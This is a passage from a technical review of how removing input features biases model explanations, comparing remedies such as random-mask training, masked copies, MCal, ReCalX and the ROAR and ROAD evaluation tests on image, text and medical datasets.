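Hase and colleagues first tested whether the method makes a classifier more accurate on masked texts. They used BERT-Base, a language model that learned by filling in hidden words, and SNLI, a set of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For each removal rule, they trained ten models with different random seeds on 10,000 pairs, then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at test time. They trained the random-mask models for 10 epochs (passes through the data) and the ordinary ones for 20, to make up for the random-mask models' doubled batches.

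Random-mask training raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points and nearly erased the differences between removal rules. Hase and colleagues report only one significant difference, of 2.23 points, between blocked attention and zero vectors when 80% of the tokens were removed.

After ordinary training, the differences had been large. Blocked attention and the mask token worked best. On SST-2, a set of sentences from movie reviews, zero vectors were up to 10.45 points less accurate than the mask token. Averaging over substitute words from a language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best rule, but this comparison is unfair. According to the supplement to Hase and colleagues' paper, each prediction for the other rules was a majority vote over ten random masks, while the averaging method, which is slow, used only one.

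The 22.9-point gain comes from one network on one dataset, and two of the three removal rates tested also occurred in training. This is good evidence that random-mask training works when the test masks resemble the training masks, but it doesn't show how well the training works on other masks.

Hase and colleagues trained ten ordinary and ten random-mask models on each of six datasets, with blocked attention as the removal rule. Each cell in the table gives the result for ordinary training, then for random-mask training. The last two columns are for random search, which tries many random sets of tokens and keeps the one with the best score.

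| Dataset | Accuracy on complete texts (%) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.84 → 85.08 | −1.54 → 15.38 | 87.36 → 84.63 |
| BoolQ | 74.16 → 73.76 | −0.58 → −2.51 | 55.78 → 31.62 |
| FEVER | 89.66 → 89.72 | −1.51 → −1.24 | 32.47 → 18.84 |
| Evidence Inference | 58.81 → 57.35 | −17.05 → −12.69 | 42.81 → 26.48 |
| SST-2 | 92.89 → 92.43 | −0.91 → 2.70 | 56.11 → 48.98 |
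| MultiRC | 68.96 → 67.76 | −7.42 → −5.97 | 35.29 → 22.19 |

Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average. These figures come from the best of ten seeds on each dataset. The 95% confidence intervals overlap on all six datasets, so no single dataset shows a clear loss. But accuracy fell on five of the six, and Hase and colleagues describe the gap as small but consistent.

### Why the explanation scores got worse

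Random search found worse explanations for the random-mask models in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Sufficiency changed most on SNLI, from −1.54 to 15.38.

The negative score is suspicious because it means that the ordinary models were, on average, more confident when given a few selected words than when given the complete text. SNLI texts have about 25 tokens, so the smallest sets contain only two, and two words are hardly enough to determine how two sentences are related. But random search tries hundreds of sets, and if the model's outputs on masked texts are erratic, some set will raise its confidence close to 100% by chance.

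Suppose a model is 95% confident about a complete text and the best two words justify 70%. The correct sufficiency score is then 25 points. If the search finds two words for which an ordinary model's erratic output is 97%, the score is −2. Training on masked texts brings the output back toward 70% and the score back toward 25. Hase and colleagues see these higher, and so worse, scores as a correction. In their view, ordinary models should not be preferred for seeming easier to explain, because that ease comes from their outputs on masked texts, which were not in their training data.

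Other results in the same experiment support this account for sufficiency. Integrated gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, doesn't search for a good score, so its score is less likely to benefit from erratic outputs. Its sufficiency improved on all five datasets for which Hase and colleagues report it, for example from 43.76 to 32.91 on SNLI. LIME doesn't optimize the score either, and on SNLI it rose from seventh of eight methods to fourth.

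The case is weaker for comprehensiveness. Integrated gradients scored worse on four of the five datasets, so the search can't be the whole reason. A model trained with words often missing may learn to use several clues where an ordinary model relies on one. If so, removing a few words affects it less, and the lower score reflects a change in the model as well as a correction. Comprehensiveness is also measured with 50% to 95% of the tokens kept, and of these rates only 50% occurred in training.

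### Masked fine-tuning

Madsen and colleagues made three changes to the method. They mask half of each batch instead of doubling it, draw the removal rate uniformly between 0% and 100%, and also mask a copy of the validation set, which they use to decide when the model is at its best. They call this masked fine-tuning and tested it with five seeds on 16 datasets, using two sizes of RoBERTa.

On average, masked fine-tuning did not reduce performance on complete texts. Masking every training text did, and it often kept training from converging, so the unmasked half of the batch is important. When every word in the input was masked, the models did about as well as always predicting the most common class. RoBERTa had done worse than that after ordinary fine-tuning.

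Masked fine-tuning was sometimes unstable for the larger RoBERTa on bAbI-2 and bAbI-3, two sets of artificial reasoning problems. In the worst case, three of five seeds failed. Madsen and colleagues left failed seeds out of the overall average but included them in the results for each dataset. They think better training settings would fix the problem. Masked fine-tuning also took roughly twice as many epochs as ordinary fine-tuning.

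One side result may be useful to anyone who can't change the training data. Training on complete texts, saving a copy of the model after each epoch, and choosing the copy that performed best on masked validation texts often worked too.

They then tested how faithful explanations of these models were. They masked the top-ranked 10% of the words, recomputed the scores, masked another 10%, and so on until no words were left. An explanation is faithful by this measure if performance falls faster than when words are masked at random. The table gives the area between the two performance curves for the smaller RoBERTa, in percent. "Signed" scores distinguish words that support a prediction from words that oppose it, while "absolute" scores don't.

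| Explanation method | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (absolute) | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Integrated gradients (absolute) | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Occlusion (absolute) | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Integrated gradients (signed) | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Occlusion (signed) | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Beam search (signed) | 56.4 | 41.1 |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that word-removal methods are the most faithful because the model now supports masking. The signed scores on SST-2 fit this conclusion. On bAbI-2, however, occlusion is no better than integrated gradients, and on both datasets, whether the scores are signed makes more difference than the type of method. Beam search was bound to do well because it searches for the most damaging removal order, and the test measures that damage.

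The experiment also doesn't show that masked fine-tuning made the explanations better. That would require the same measurement on ordinary models, which Madsen and colleagues left out because the test isn't valid for a model that can't handle masks. They report higher results than an earlier method that retrains the model after each removal, but they call this comparison imperfect.

### ResNet-50 with half its patches removed

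Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet with a random half of the patches blacked out in every image. Training used the same settings as for the ordinary network (90 epochs on four graphics processors) and took about 20 hours. The new network's predictions stayed the same through many more patch removals than the ordinary network's did.

The retrained network's LIME explanations also became distinguishable from random ones. In the top-k ablation test, the ordinary ResNet-50 had shown almost no difference between LIME and random scores. For the retrained network, removing the patches ranked highest by its own LIME scores changed its predictions faster than removing those ranked highest by random scores or by the LIME scores of another ResNet-50 or a vision transformer. In Jain and colleagues' examples, the highlighted patches also lie on the object more often, though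 the researchers caution that an explanation can look sensible to people and still be wrong.

This is the best evidence that random-mask training can fix explanations of a convolutional network. The evidence is narrow, though, because the training, the scores, and the test all used black patches. Gray squares might still distort the retrained network's predictions.

The training data also included no complete images, so the network may be slightly less accurate on them. Both tests compare the network's predictions with its own earlier ones, so they wouldn't reveal a loss of accuracy. Madsen and colleagues' results with only masked texts suggest such a loss is possible, so keeping half of the training images complete would be a sensible precaution.

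### Recent uses

In 2026, researchers use random-mask training both as a baseline and as a tool in other work. Sridhar and colleagues compared their own correction method against it. They fine-tuned models on inputs with each feature removed with probability ½. After fine-tuning, the divergence between class frequencies on masked and clean inputs, averaged over removal rates, was 0.0007 for brain scans, 0.022 for breast tissue and about 0.006 for each of three medical tables. The good results on images did not carry over to a large language model. For Llama-3.1 on two sets of medical exam questions, the divergence was 0.15 and 0.17, about as high as for the image classifiers before any fine-tuning.

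The low values for images also show that the effect of training near one removal rate can carry over to other rates, at least for class frequencies. Errors in individual predictions can cancel out in these frequencies.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* trains models with random masks to predict from any subset of features, in order to find out which are informative. For images, it freezes a pretrained network, masks the network's final internal features and trains only a small classifier on them, for up to twice the usual number of epochs. This takes little compute, but it doesn't help explain the role of image patches, because the frozen network never processes an image with patches missing.

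### How the training fails

The most likely failure is that the masks at test time differ from those in training. One can detect much of this problem with labeled data, because p(y | x_S) is a distribution over labels. One way is to remove random features from a test set at many rates and plot the average log loss against the rate. For the best possible model, the loss never falls as more features are removed, since less information can't improve predictions on average. With everything removed, the loss equals the entropy of the class frequencies, which is 0.69 for two equally common classes.

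If the loss rises and then falls, the model performs badly at removal rates near the peak. If the loss exceeds its final value, the model would have a lower loss if it ignored the input and predicted the class frequencies. For Hase and colleagues' models, the range to watch is 5% to 45% removal, which lies between the complete texts and the lightest training masks.

This check works only for masks that are independent of the label. When a mask comes from an explanation, its shape may carry information about the label, and the loss may be low for that reason. The MaSF test suits that case better because it examines the network's internal values and needs no labels.

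Although accuracy on complete inputs is easy to measure, a small loss can go unnoticed. A loss of 0.7 points is smaller than the usual variation between test samples, so one should compare several seeds of each kind of model. The comparison should include failed runs, because someone who trains only one model may get a failed run.

Finally, the random seed still has some influence. The derivation describes the best possible model, but a real model sees only a tiny fraction of all masks, and its starting weights and the order of the data still affect how it handles the rest. Hase and colleagues say they can't rule this out. Their results suggest that the influence shrinks, since the 95% confidence interval for LIME's comprehensiveness was narrower for the random-mask models on all six datasets (±2.18 instead of ±4.84 on MultiRC). But these intervals combine variation between seeds with variation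 between test texts, and the scores were also lower. A more direct check is to compare how much the outputs of several seeds vary on complete and on masked inputs, as suggested earlier for ordinary models. If they still vary much more on masked inputs, the model saw too few masks in training or the masks covered too narrow a range.

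## Corrections that leave the original weights unchanged

Random-mask training produces a new classifier, which is of little use for explaining decisions that an existing one has already made. A hospital may also be unable to retrain its classifier because a vendor supplies it or a regulator approved that exact version. Two remedies leave the original model unchanged. One trains a masked copy, a second model that takes a masked input and estimates what the original would output for the complete input. The other keeps running the original on masked inputs and corrects its outputs with a small formula.

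### Training a masked copy

Covert, Kim and Lee made masked copies of vision transformers by fine-tuning a duplicate of the original. Let f(x) be the original's probabilities for all the classes, given the complete image x, and let g(x_S) be the copy's probabilities, given only the patches in S. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the original on a complete image and record f(x).
2. Draw the number of patches to keep, with every number equally likely, and choose that many at random.
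3. Run the copy on those patches to get g(x_S).
4. Adjust the copy's weights to reduce the KL divergence between the two, D_KL(f(x) ‖ g(x_S)).

No step uses a label, so a hospital could train the copy on scans that nobody has diagnosed.

The loss can't reach zero, because many complete images share the same few patches and the original gives them different outputs. To find the best compromise, fix the mask and the remaining features, and average the loss over all complete inputs that share them. Writing E[·] for that average,

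$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_y f_y(x)\ln\frac{f_y(x)}{g_y(x_S)}\Bigr]=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_y f_y(x)\ln f_y(x)\Bigr]-\sum_y \mathbb{E}[f_y(x)\,|\,x_S]\,\ln g_y(x_S).$$

The first term on the right doesn't involve the copy. The second is the log loss from the previous section, with the original's average probabilities in place of the label frequencies, so it is smallest when the copy outputs exactly those averages:

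$$g^*(x_S)=\mathbb{E}[f(x)\,|\,x_S].$$

This is the benchmark m(S) of the original model. A perfect masked copy therefore gives the outputs the original would give without missingness bias. As with random-mask training, the result holds only for masks that occur in training and don't depend on the image.

Suppose three X-rays are equally common and look the same in the remaining patches. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 of being abnormal. The copy's average loss is 0.157 if it outputs 0.5, 0.137 if it outputs 0.6, and 0.159 if it outputs 0.7. The loss is lowest at 0.6, the average of the original model's three probabilities.

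Swapping f and g in the KL divergence, or matching logits by squared error, moves the minimum to 0.64, because both losses average the logits instead of the probabilities. SHAP values for probabilities would then have a small error that more training can't remove.

When nothing is missing, only one complete input is possible, so the copy should agree with the original model. Comparing the two on new, complete inputs tests this. If they differ noticeably, the copy is unlikely to be accurate on masked inputs.

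In the patch-removal experiment described earlier, masked copies stayed closest to the original model's full-image predictions at every removal rate. However, Covert, Kim and Lee trained the copies for 50 epochs, compared with 25 for the original classifiers.

A masked copy also does not reduce the number of runs an explanation needs. Covert, Kim and Lee found that KernelSHAP, a standard way of estimating Shapley values from sampled masks, needed more than 100,000 runs to converge for a vision transformer. So they trained a third model to output the Shapley values of all the patches in one run. Training it took about 19 hours for ImageNette and 60 hours for the MURA X-rays. This model learns from the copy's outputs, so any errors in the copy carry over to it.

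### Matching the original or matching the labels

The second model could instead learn from true labels. EVAL-X, an evaluation model introduced in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, learns to predict the label from any subset of the input. Its target is p(y | x_S), the same as in random-mask training, and does not depend on the original model. This target differs from the masked copy's target unless the original model's probabilities are correct.

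The difference is largest when the original has learned something wrong. For example, a hospital might stamp a tag on some X-rays, and the original might give any tagged X-ray a 0.95 probability of being abnormal, although only 60% of them are. If only the tag is visible, a good masked copy outputs 0.95 and EVAL-X outputs 0.60. The 0.95 would help an engineer find the fault, while the 0.60 shows what can actually be inferred about the patient from the tag.

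EVAL-X, unlike a masked copy, is meant to detect explanations that encode the label in the choice of features. Such a code can develop when an explanation method trains two networks together, one that selects features and one that predicts the label from the selection. For example, the selector could always show a patch from the left edge for "tumor" and one from the right edge for "healthy", and the predictor would learn to infer the label from the patch's position. EVAL-X is trained on random selections, where a patch's position is unrelated to the label, so it predicts poorly from features that work only as a code. *Have We Learned to Explain?* uses EVAL-X this way and also proposes REAL-X, an explanation method that trains its selector using a predictor trained on random selections.

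EVAL-X can therefore show whether the selected features contain evidence about the label, but not whether the original model used that evidence. Running LIME or SHAP on EVAL-X instead of the original model would explain the data.

### MCal: an affine map on the logits

Sridhar and colleagues avoid training a second network. Their method, MCal, freezes the original and changes only its logits. If z is the list of m logits, one for each class, the corrected logits are

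$$R(z)=Wz+b,$$

where W is an m×m matrix and b is a list of m numbers. A map of this form is called affine.

Suppose black patches raise the "healthy" logit by 3. A masked scan with a visible tumor gets logits of 1.0 for "tumor" and 2.5 for "healthy", so the prediction is wrong. If b subtracts 3 from the "healthy" logit and W changes nothing, the corrected logits are 1.0 and −0.5, and the prediction is "tumor" again. W can scale the logits or mix them, for instance by lowering one class's logit when another's is high.

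To fit the map, Sridhar and colleagues run the network on complete inputs and record the predicted classes. They then mask the inputs, run the network again and record the logits. Finally, they choose W and b to minimize the log loss of the corrected logits, treating the class predicted for the complete input as the right answer. Once the logits were available, a fit of 5,000 steps took five seconds or less at every training set size tested.

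The map has m² + m parameters, which is 6 for two classes, 20 for the four diagnoses in the brain-scan data and 1,001,000 for ImageNet's thousand classes. With so many parameters, the map can fit its training examples perfectly without improving on new ones. Sridhar and colleagues recommend either a penalty on large values or a diagonal W, which rescales each logit separately and needs only 2,000 parameters for a thousand classes.

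Because the bias depends on the removal rate, the paper also recommends fitting a separate map for each of several rates and using the map whose rate is closest to the input's. LIME's masked inputs have different removal rates, so a single explanation would use many maps.

### What convexity guarantees

The loss is convex in W and b, which means that it has no local minimum that is worse than the best one. For one masked input with corrected logits r and target class c, the log loss is

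$$\ln\sum_k e^{r_k}-r_c.$$

The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a convex function of r, and subtracting r_c keeps it convex. Because the network is frozen, z is fixed for each input, so r = Wz + b is affine in the entries of W and b. A convex function of an affine function is convex, and so is an average of convex functions. The average loss is therefore convex in W and b, which is not guaranteed when training a whole network.

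Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the fit will always converge to the same optimal solution. This is slightly too strong, because a convex loss need not have a finite minimum. At a removal rate of zero, the target is the class with the largest logit, so scaling up all the logits keeps lowering the loss. The map then pushes the model's confidence toward 100%, and how far it gets depends on when training stops. The simplest solution is to leave complete inputs uncorrected, since nothing is missing from them. The same problem can occur at low removal rates if the masked logits separate the target classes perfectly, and a penalty on large values helps in that case.

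MCal's use of the original model's predicted class as its target is also questionable. In the earlier example, the model predicts "abnormal" for two of the three X-rays, so the output that minimizes MCal's loss is 0.67, while the benchmark m(S) is 0.60. Using the model's probabilities as the target would make the best output match m(S), and the loss would still be convex. This looks like the better choice for someone who explains probabilities.

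### Results on eight medical datasets

Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on the eight medical datasets they had used to measure the bias. The first three rows of the table are for the vision transformer ViT-B16, the next two for Llama-3.1 and the last three for XGBoost. Each figure is the KL divergence between class frequencies on masked and clean inputs, averaged over removal rates.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Replacement | Retraining | Architecture | MCal |
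|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.151 | **0.0007** | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.027 | 0.150 | **0.0088** |
| Breast tissue | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.022 | 0.154 | **0.0043** |
| MedQA | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.027 | **0.0009** |
| MedMCQA | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.140 | **0.0090** |
| PhysioNet | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.0056 | 0.081 | **0.0050** |
| Breast Cancer | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | **0.00002** |
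| CTG | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | **0.0034** |

"Replacement" means filling in the average color for images, deleting words for text, and filling in the column's mean for tables. "Retraining" means fine-tuning the model while removing each feature with probability ½. "Architecture" means blocking attention to removed inputs for the transformer and Llama, and leaving cells empty for XGBoost.

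MCal had the lowest divergence on seven of the eight datasets. On brain scans, retraining's divergence was about a tenth of MCal's, and on PhysioNet the two were nearly tied. For two classes that start out equally common, a divergence of 0.118 corresponds to a shift to 74% and 26%, 0.0074 to 56% and 44%, and 0.0007 to about 52% and 48%.

The comparison favors MCal in one respect, because it used a separate map for each removal rate, while each retrained model had to handle all the rates. Sridhar and colleagues report that a single map for all rates typically does worse than retraining. When they trained the table models for longer, retraining sometimes beat MCal, but the single map also sometimes beat retraining.

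The tables also give some idea of how noisy the figures are. Sridhar and colleagues describe both the uncorrected and the replacement versions as filling empty cells with the column's mean, so their results should match, but they differ by up to 0.042. MCal's improvements in these tables are about 0.1, well above that difference, but on PhysioNet its lead of 0.0006 over retraining is too small to be meaningful.

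XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values made the bias worse on Breast Cancer and CTG. XGBoost learns which branch of each tree to follow when a value is missing from gaps in its training data. The bias may have worsened because the training tables had few such gaps to learn from.

Sridhar and colleagues also compared MCal with two standard ways of correcting a model's confidence. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one positive number. This never changes which logit is largest, and the divergence measure counts only predicted classes, so temperature scaling cannot change the divergence. It stayed at 0.102 on Breast Cancer and went from 0.170 to 0.165 on chest X-rays, a small difference that could have come from the random masks. Platt scaling, which rescales and shifts each logit separately, can change predictions, but it raised the divergence on both datasets.

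MCal needs the logits, so it can't correct a model whose provider returns only answers. Sridhar and colleagues demonstrated it on a commercial model, GPT-4o-mini, using selected MedQA questions. In one question about drug side effects, the word "hematuria" (blood in the urine) gained importance and "suprapubic" (above the pubic bone) lost some. They say this may make more medical sense but that experts would have to confirm it. A few selected questions can't show that the new scores are more accurate.

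### Whether the explanations improved

Sridhar and colleagues also report that, for brain scans, LIME and SHAP had better sufficiency scores after correction, meaning that the model lost less confidence when only the top-ranked patches remained. This result depends on which model computes the score. Their formula refers only to "a classifier f", but they say they are comparing calibrated and uncalibrated models, so they evidently scored each model on its own outputs.

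In that case the score can improve without any change in the ranking. Suppose the original model is 95% confident in "tumor" for a complete scan and 30% confident when only the top patches remain, which gives a sufficiency of 0.65. If the correction raises the 30% to 80%, the sufficiency falls to 0.15 for the same patches. In the notation of Sridhar and colleagues, f returns logits. If they computed the score from these, a map that only shrinks the logits would also lower it.

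Comprehensiveness also fell, which Sridhar and colleagues count as better robustness, although a good ranking normally has a high value. Both scores should fall if masking affects the corrected outputs less, even if the ranking is no better. A fairer test would score both models' rankings with a single model, such as a masked copy.

### ReCalX: one temperature per removal rate

Decker and colleagues correct a different fault. A model may make the right prediction for a masked input but be far too confident in it, which distorts any score computed from probabilities. Their method, ReCalX, divides the removal rates into equal ranges and fits a temperature T for each, so the corrected probabilities are

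$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

With two classes, a logit of 4.6 means a probability of 0.99. A temperature of 2 lowers this to 0.91, and a temperature of 4 to 0.76. Decker and colleagues choose the temperatures that minimize log loss on true labels. They use 200 validation inputs and mask each one ten times for every range. Using more than about ten ranges brought little further benefit.

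The table gives the largest calibration error, measured as a KL divergence, at any removal rate for ImageNet classifiers when the removed pixels are set to zero.

| Network | Uncorrected | One temperature, fitted on complete images | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

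Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted on complete images, made the vision transformer worse. It also raised the largest error in seven of eight tests on tabular data. A model can be underconfident on complete inputs and overconfident on masked ones, in which case a temperature that corrects the first problem worsens the second. Good calibration on ordinary data therefore does not show that a model's confidence is right when inputs are masked to explain its predictions.

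On tabular data, ReCalX reduced the largest error by 7% to 92%. Errors grew with the removal rate for most models, but ResNet-50's were worst at low rates, so one can't guess the right temperatures for one network from those of another.

Explanations also became more stable. Decker and colleagues made tiny changes to 200 ImageNet images and measured how much the importance scores moved. With zeroed pixels, the average change in LIME's scores for the vision transformer fell from 1.50 to 1.16, and the average fell for every network and explanation method they tried. Stability alone doesn't make scores correct, since a method that gave every image the same scores would be perfectly stable. The earlier remove-and-retrain result, in which the new rankings picked out more useful table columns, is better evidence.

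Decker and colleagues require a correction to be "information-preserving", meaning that for every set S, the corrected outputs carry as much information about the label as the original ones. Temperature scaling meets this condition because multiplying the logits by T undoes it. The condition is weak by itself, since a map that swapped "tumor" and "healthy" could also be undone and would therefore meet it. Temperature scaling also keeps the classes ranked in their original order, which is a more useful safeguard.

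The same safeguard means that ReCalX can't correct a drift in the predictions. If a classifier labels every masked scan "healthy", it will still do so after the correction, but with less confidence. ReCalX also adjusts the output for the complete input. If the original model was 99% confident and the corrected model is 91% confident, the Shapley values add up to a total based on the 91%. That suits someone who wants to know which features support a trustworthy probability, but not someone who has to explain the original model's 99%.

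### How much an output correction can repair

Sridhar and colleagues conclude from MCal's results that missingness bias is often "a superficial artifact of the model's output space" rather than a deep flaw in what the network has learned. The low divergences support this conclusion for the drift in predicted classes, at least in models with few classes, but they are much weaker evidence about individual inputs.

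One reason is that MCal's fit forces certain averages to be right. The slope of its loss with respect to the k-th number in b is

$$\text{average corrected probability of class }k-\text{share of clean predictions in class }k.$$

The slope is zero at the minimum, so the two are equal on the data used for fitting. They would be equal even if the network's outputs for masked scans had nothing to do with the scans. The published measure counts predicted classes instead of averaging probabilities, so fitting doesn't guarantee a low value, but errors can still cancel out and make the value low.

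Accuracy is a better check because each prediction is scored separately. Sridhar and colleagues measured it on brain scans, MedQA and PhysioNet. They say in one place that accuracy improved at every removal rate and in another that it was comparable, so the correction apparently didn't lower accuracy, but the gains may have been small.

A map on the logits, such as MCal, also can't recover evidence that the network failed to extract. If black squares disrupt the early layers so badly that a scan with a visible tumor and a healthy scan produce the same logits, every map gives both scans the same corrected output. MCal might be able to correct ResNet-50's confusion of masked photographs with crossword puzzles if "flatworm" still had the next-highest logit, but Sridhar and colleagues didn't test a thousand-class model.

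These corrections are also limited in how they can change importance rankings. The formula for one feature's lead over another, given in the section on importance scores, compares only sets of equal size, and inputs with the same removal rate get the same correction. For a two-class model with a single logit, MCal amounts to multiplying the logit by one number and adding another, and ReCalX divides it by the temperature. As long as the correction keeps a higher logit higher, it can't change the sign of any comparison in the formula, only how much each comparison contributes to the lead.

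In the invented scan whose bias depended on the background, the logit was −2.2 for the tumor alone and −1.4 for the background alone. Because both inputs have one feature missing, the background stays ahead after any such correction, even though the tumor is more important. A single MCal map can't change the order of Shapley values computed on the logit, because it multiplies every score by the same positive number. Two-class XGBoost models normally have a single logit, so MCal could achieve its nearly perfect divergence on Breast Cancer and still leave the rankings as wrong as before.

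With more classes, W can mix the logits, so MCal may be able to improve the rankings. One could find out by training a copy of the same network on masked inputs and comparing its outputs with the corrected ones on new masked inputs. As shown earlier, the average KL divergence from the original's full-input output is the sum of lost information and error, and the lost information is the same for both methods. If MCal's divergence is as low as the copy's, the bias was superficial for that model and removal rule, and MCal, which takes less compute, is enough. If it is clearly higher, the difference is error that the affine map did not remove.

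## Retraining a classifier to judge explanations

Missingness bias can distort both an explanation's scores and the removal tests used to judge it. To avoid distorting the tests, Hooker and colleagues proposed training a new classifier on the masked inputs, so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. Researchers widely use this test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), to compare explanation methods for images. Later work found that retraining introduces other distortions.

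### How ROAR works

1. Train a classifier and compute an explanation of its output for every training and test image.
2. Choose a removal rate, such as 50%. In each image, replace the half of the pixels that the explanation ranks highest with the dataset's average color.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the modified training images, with their original labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on the modified test images. Lower is better, because removing the important pixels should leave less to learn from.

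The masks follow the ranking given by the explanation being tested, so each explanation method needs its own modified dataset and newly trained classifiers. Random masks serve only as a control.

When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet images, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A retrained network reached 63.5%, so most of the information was still there. They also tested artificial data in which only four of 16 features were informative about the label, and ranked the features in exactly the wrong order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the worst possible ranking look good, but held steady with retraining until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

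In their main experiment, Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on ImageNet, a set of food photographs and a set of bird photographs. They removed the top-ranked pixels at five rates, and in a variant they kept those pixels instead, which produced 540 modified datasets. They trained five networks on each dataset, 2,700 in all.

The three basic methods were plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the output back to the pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad build on these by computing the scores for 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared scores, and VarGrad takes the variance of the scores. The Sobel filter, a second control, marks edges. The table shows the accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, when 10% of the pixels remain.

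| Ranking | Top 90% removed (lower is better) | Only top 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5 | 63.6 |
| Sobel filter | 65.9 | 65.8 |
| Gradients | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 70.4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradients) | 11.1 | 63.3 |
| VarGrad (gradients) | 10.4 | 53.4 |

Three popular methods did worse than random (first column), which is the result that made ROAR well known. This held on all three datasets at nearly every removal rate, although guided backpropagation was slightly better than random at 10%.

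The second column, which gets less attention, almost reverses the order. VarGrad is best when its top pixels are removed and worst when only they are kept, while guided backpropagation goes from worst to best. Hooker and colleagues concluded that the keeping test separates the methods poorly because most of its results lie close together. But a good ranking should do well in both tests, so the reversal is also a reason to doubt that either test measures only ranking quality.

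Hooker and colleagues acknowledged two limits of ROAR. If several regions carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. The retrained classifier also differs from the one being explained, so an explanation may score well by highlighting features that are informative in the data, even if the original model didn't use them.

### Mask leakage

ROAR is prone to mask leakage, because its masks come from an explanation and their shape or position can reveal the label. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) mentioned this problem briefly, and *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) analyzed and measured it.

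Their example is a classifier that must predict whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good explanation ranks the object's pixels highest, so ROAR paints over the object. A classifier retrained on these images can then infer the answer from the position of the painted area. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the good explanation a bad score.

Let C be the label, M the mask and x′ the masked image. The mutual information I(A; B) is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, in bits. Rong and colleagues split the information that a masked image gives about the label into three parts:

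$$I(x';C)=\underbrace{I(x';C\,|\,M)}_{\text{remaining pixels}}+\underbrace{I(M;C)}_{\text{mask}}-\underbrace{I(M;C\,|\,x')}_{\text{hidden part of the mask}}$$

The last term is the information the mask would add for someone who has already seen the masked image. Suppose half of the objects are on the left, the background is plain, and the mask covers exactly the object. With a gray fill that stands out, the sum is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If the fill blended in so well that nobody could find the gap, the sum would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and the new classifier could only guess.

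Rong and colleagues tested how much real masks leak by training a ResNet-18 on the masks alone for CIFAR-10, without pixel values. With the masks of one method, a SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. A small network could also identify, almost without error, which pixels had been filled with the average color, so the usual fill hides very little of the mask.

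To make the fill less visible, they replace each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbors, with a weight of 1/6 for the four that share a side with it and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. Where neighboring pixels are also missing, solving a system of linear equations gives all the missing values at once. They then add a little random noise to make the averages harder to recognize.

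Rong and colleagues ranked eight explanation methods with two tests, one that removed the most important pixels first and one that removed the least important first. With the average-color fill, the rank correlation between the tests was −0.01, no better than chance. With the new fill, it was 0.61. The new fill also raised the correlation between rankings with and without retraining from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first. They therefore dropped the retraining. Their version, ROAD ("remove and debias"), took 33 seconds per explanation method instead of 65 minutes.

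Tests can agree and still be wrong if they share an error. The fill is also based on less information when a whole object is missing, so it becomes a large smooth patch. This patch may reveal the mask's outline and be unlike the original classifier's training images.

Covert, Kim and Lee used ROAR as one of several tests for vision transformers. These models allow another check, which is to retrain the transformer without position encodings so that it can't use the location of the gaps. If the ranking of the explanation methods changes, the location of the gaps may have influenced the first result. However, the ranking could also change because the transformer loses the arrangement of the remaining patches, which is legitimate evidence.

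### Smooth masks

ROAR also tends to favor explanations whose masks form solid areas. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) showed this on a set of bird photographs, using two random masks as controls. Removing a random half of the pixels left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28%. By ROAR's standard, the rectangle is a far better explanation, although neither mask contains any information about the model.

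They then blurred the importance maps of real explanation methods before running the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had similarly found that smoothing one method's maps on CIFAR-10 raised its score to about the level of the best methods.

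Song and colleagues correctly conclude that a better score doesn't show that a map contains more information about the model, but a blurred map could still rank the inputs better. Averaging ten thermometer readings also discards information, yet the average is usually closer to the true temperature than a single reading. This defense doesn't apply to the random rectangle, so the rectangle is stronger evidence of a bias than the blurred map.

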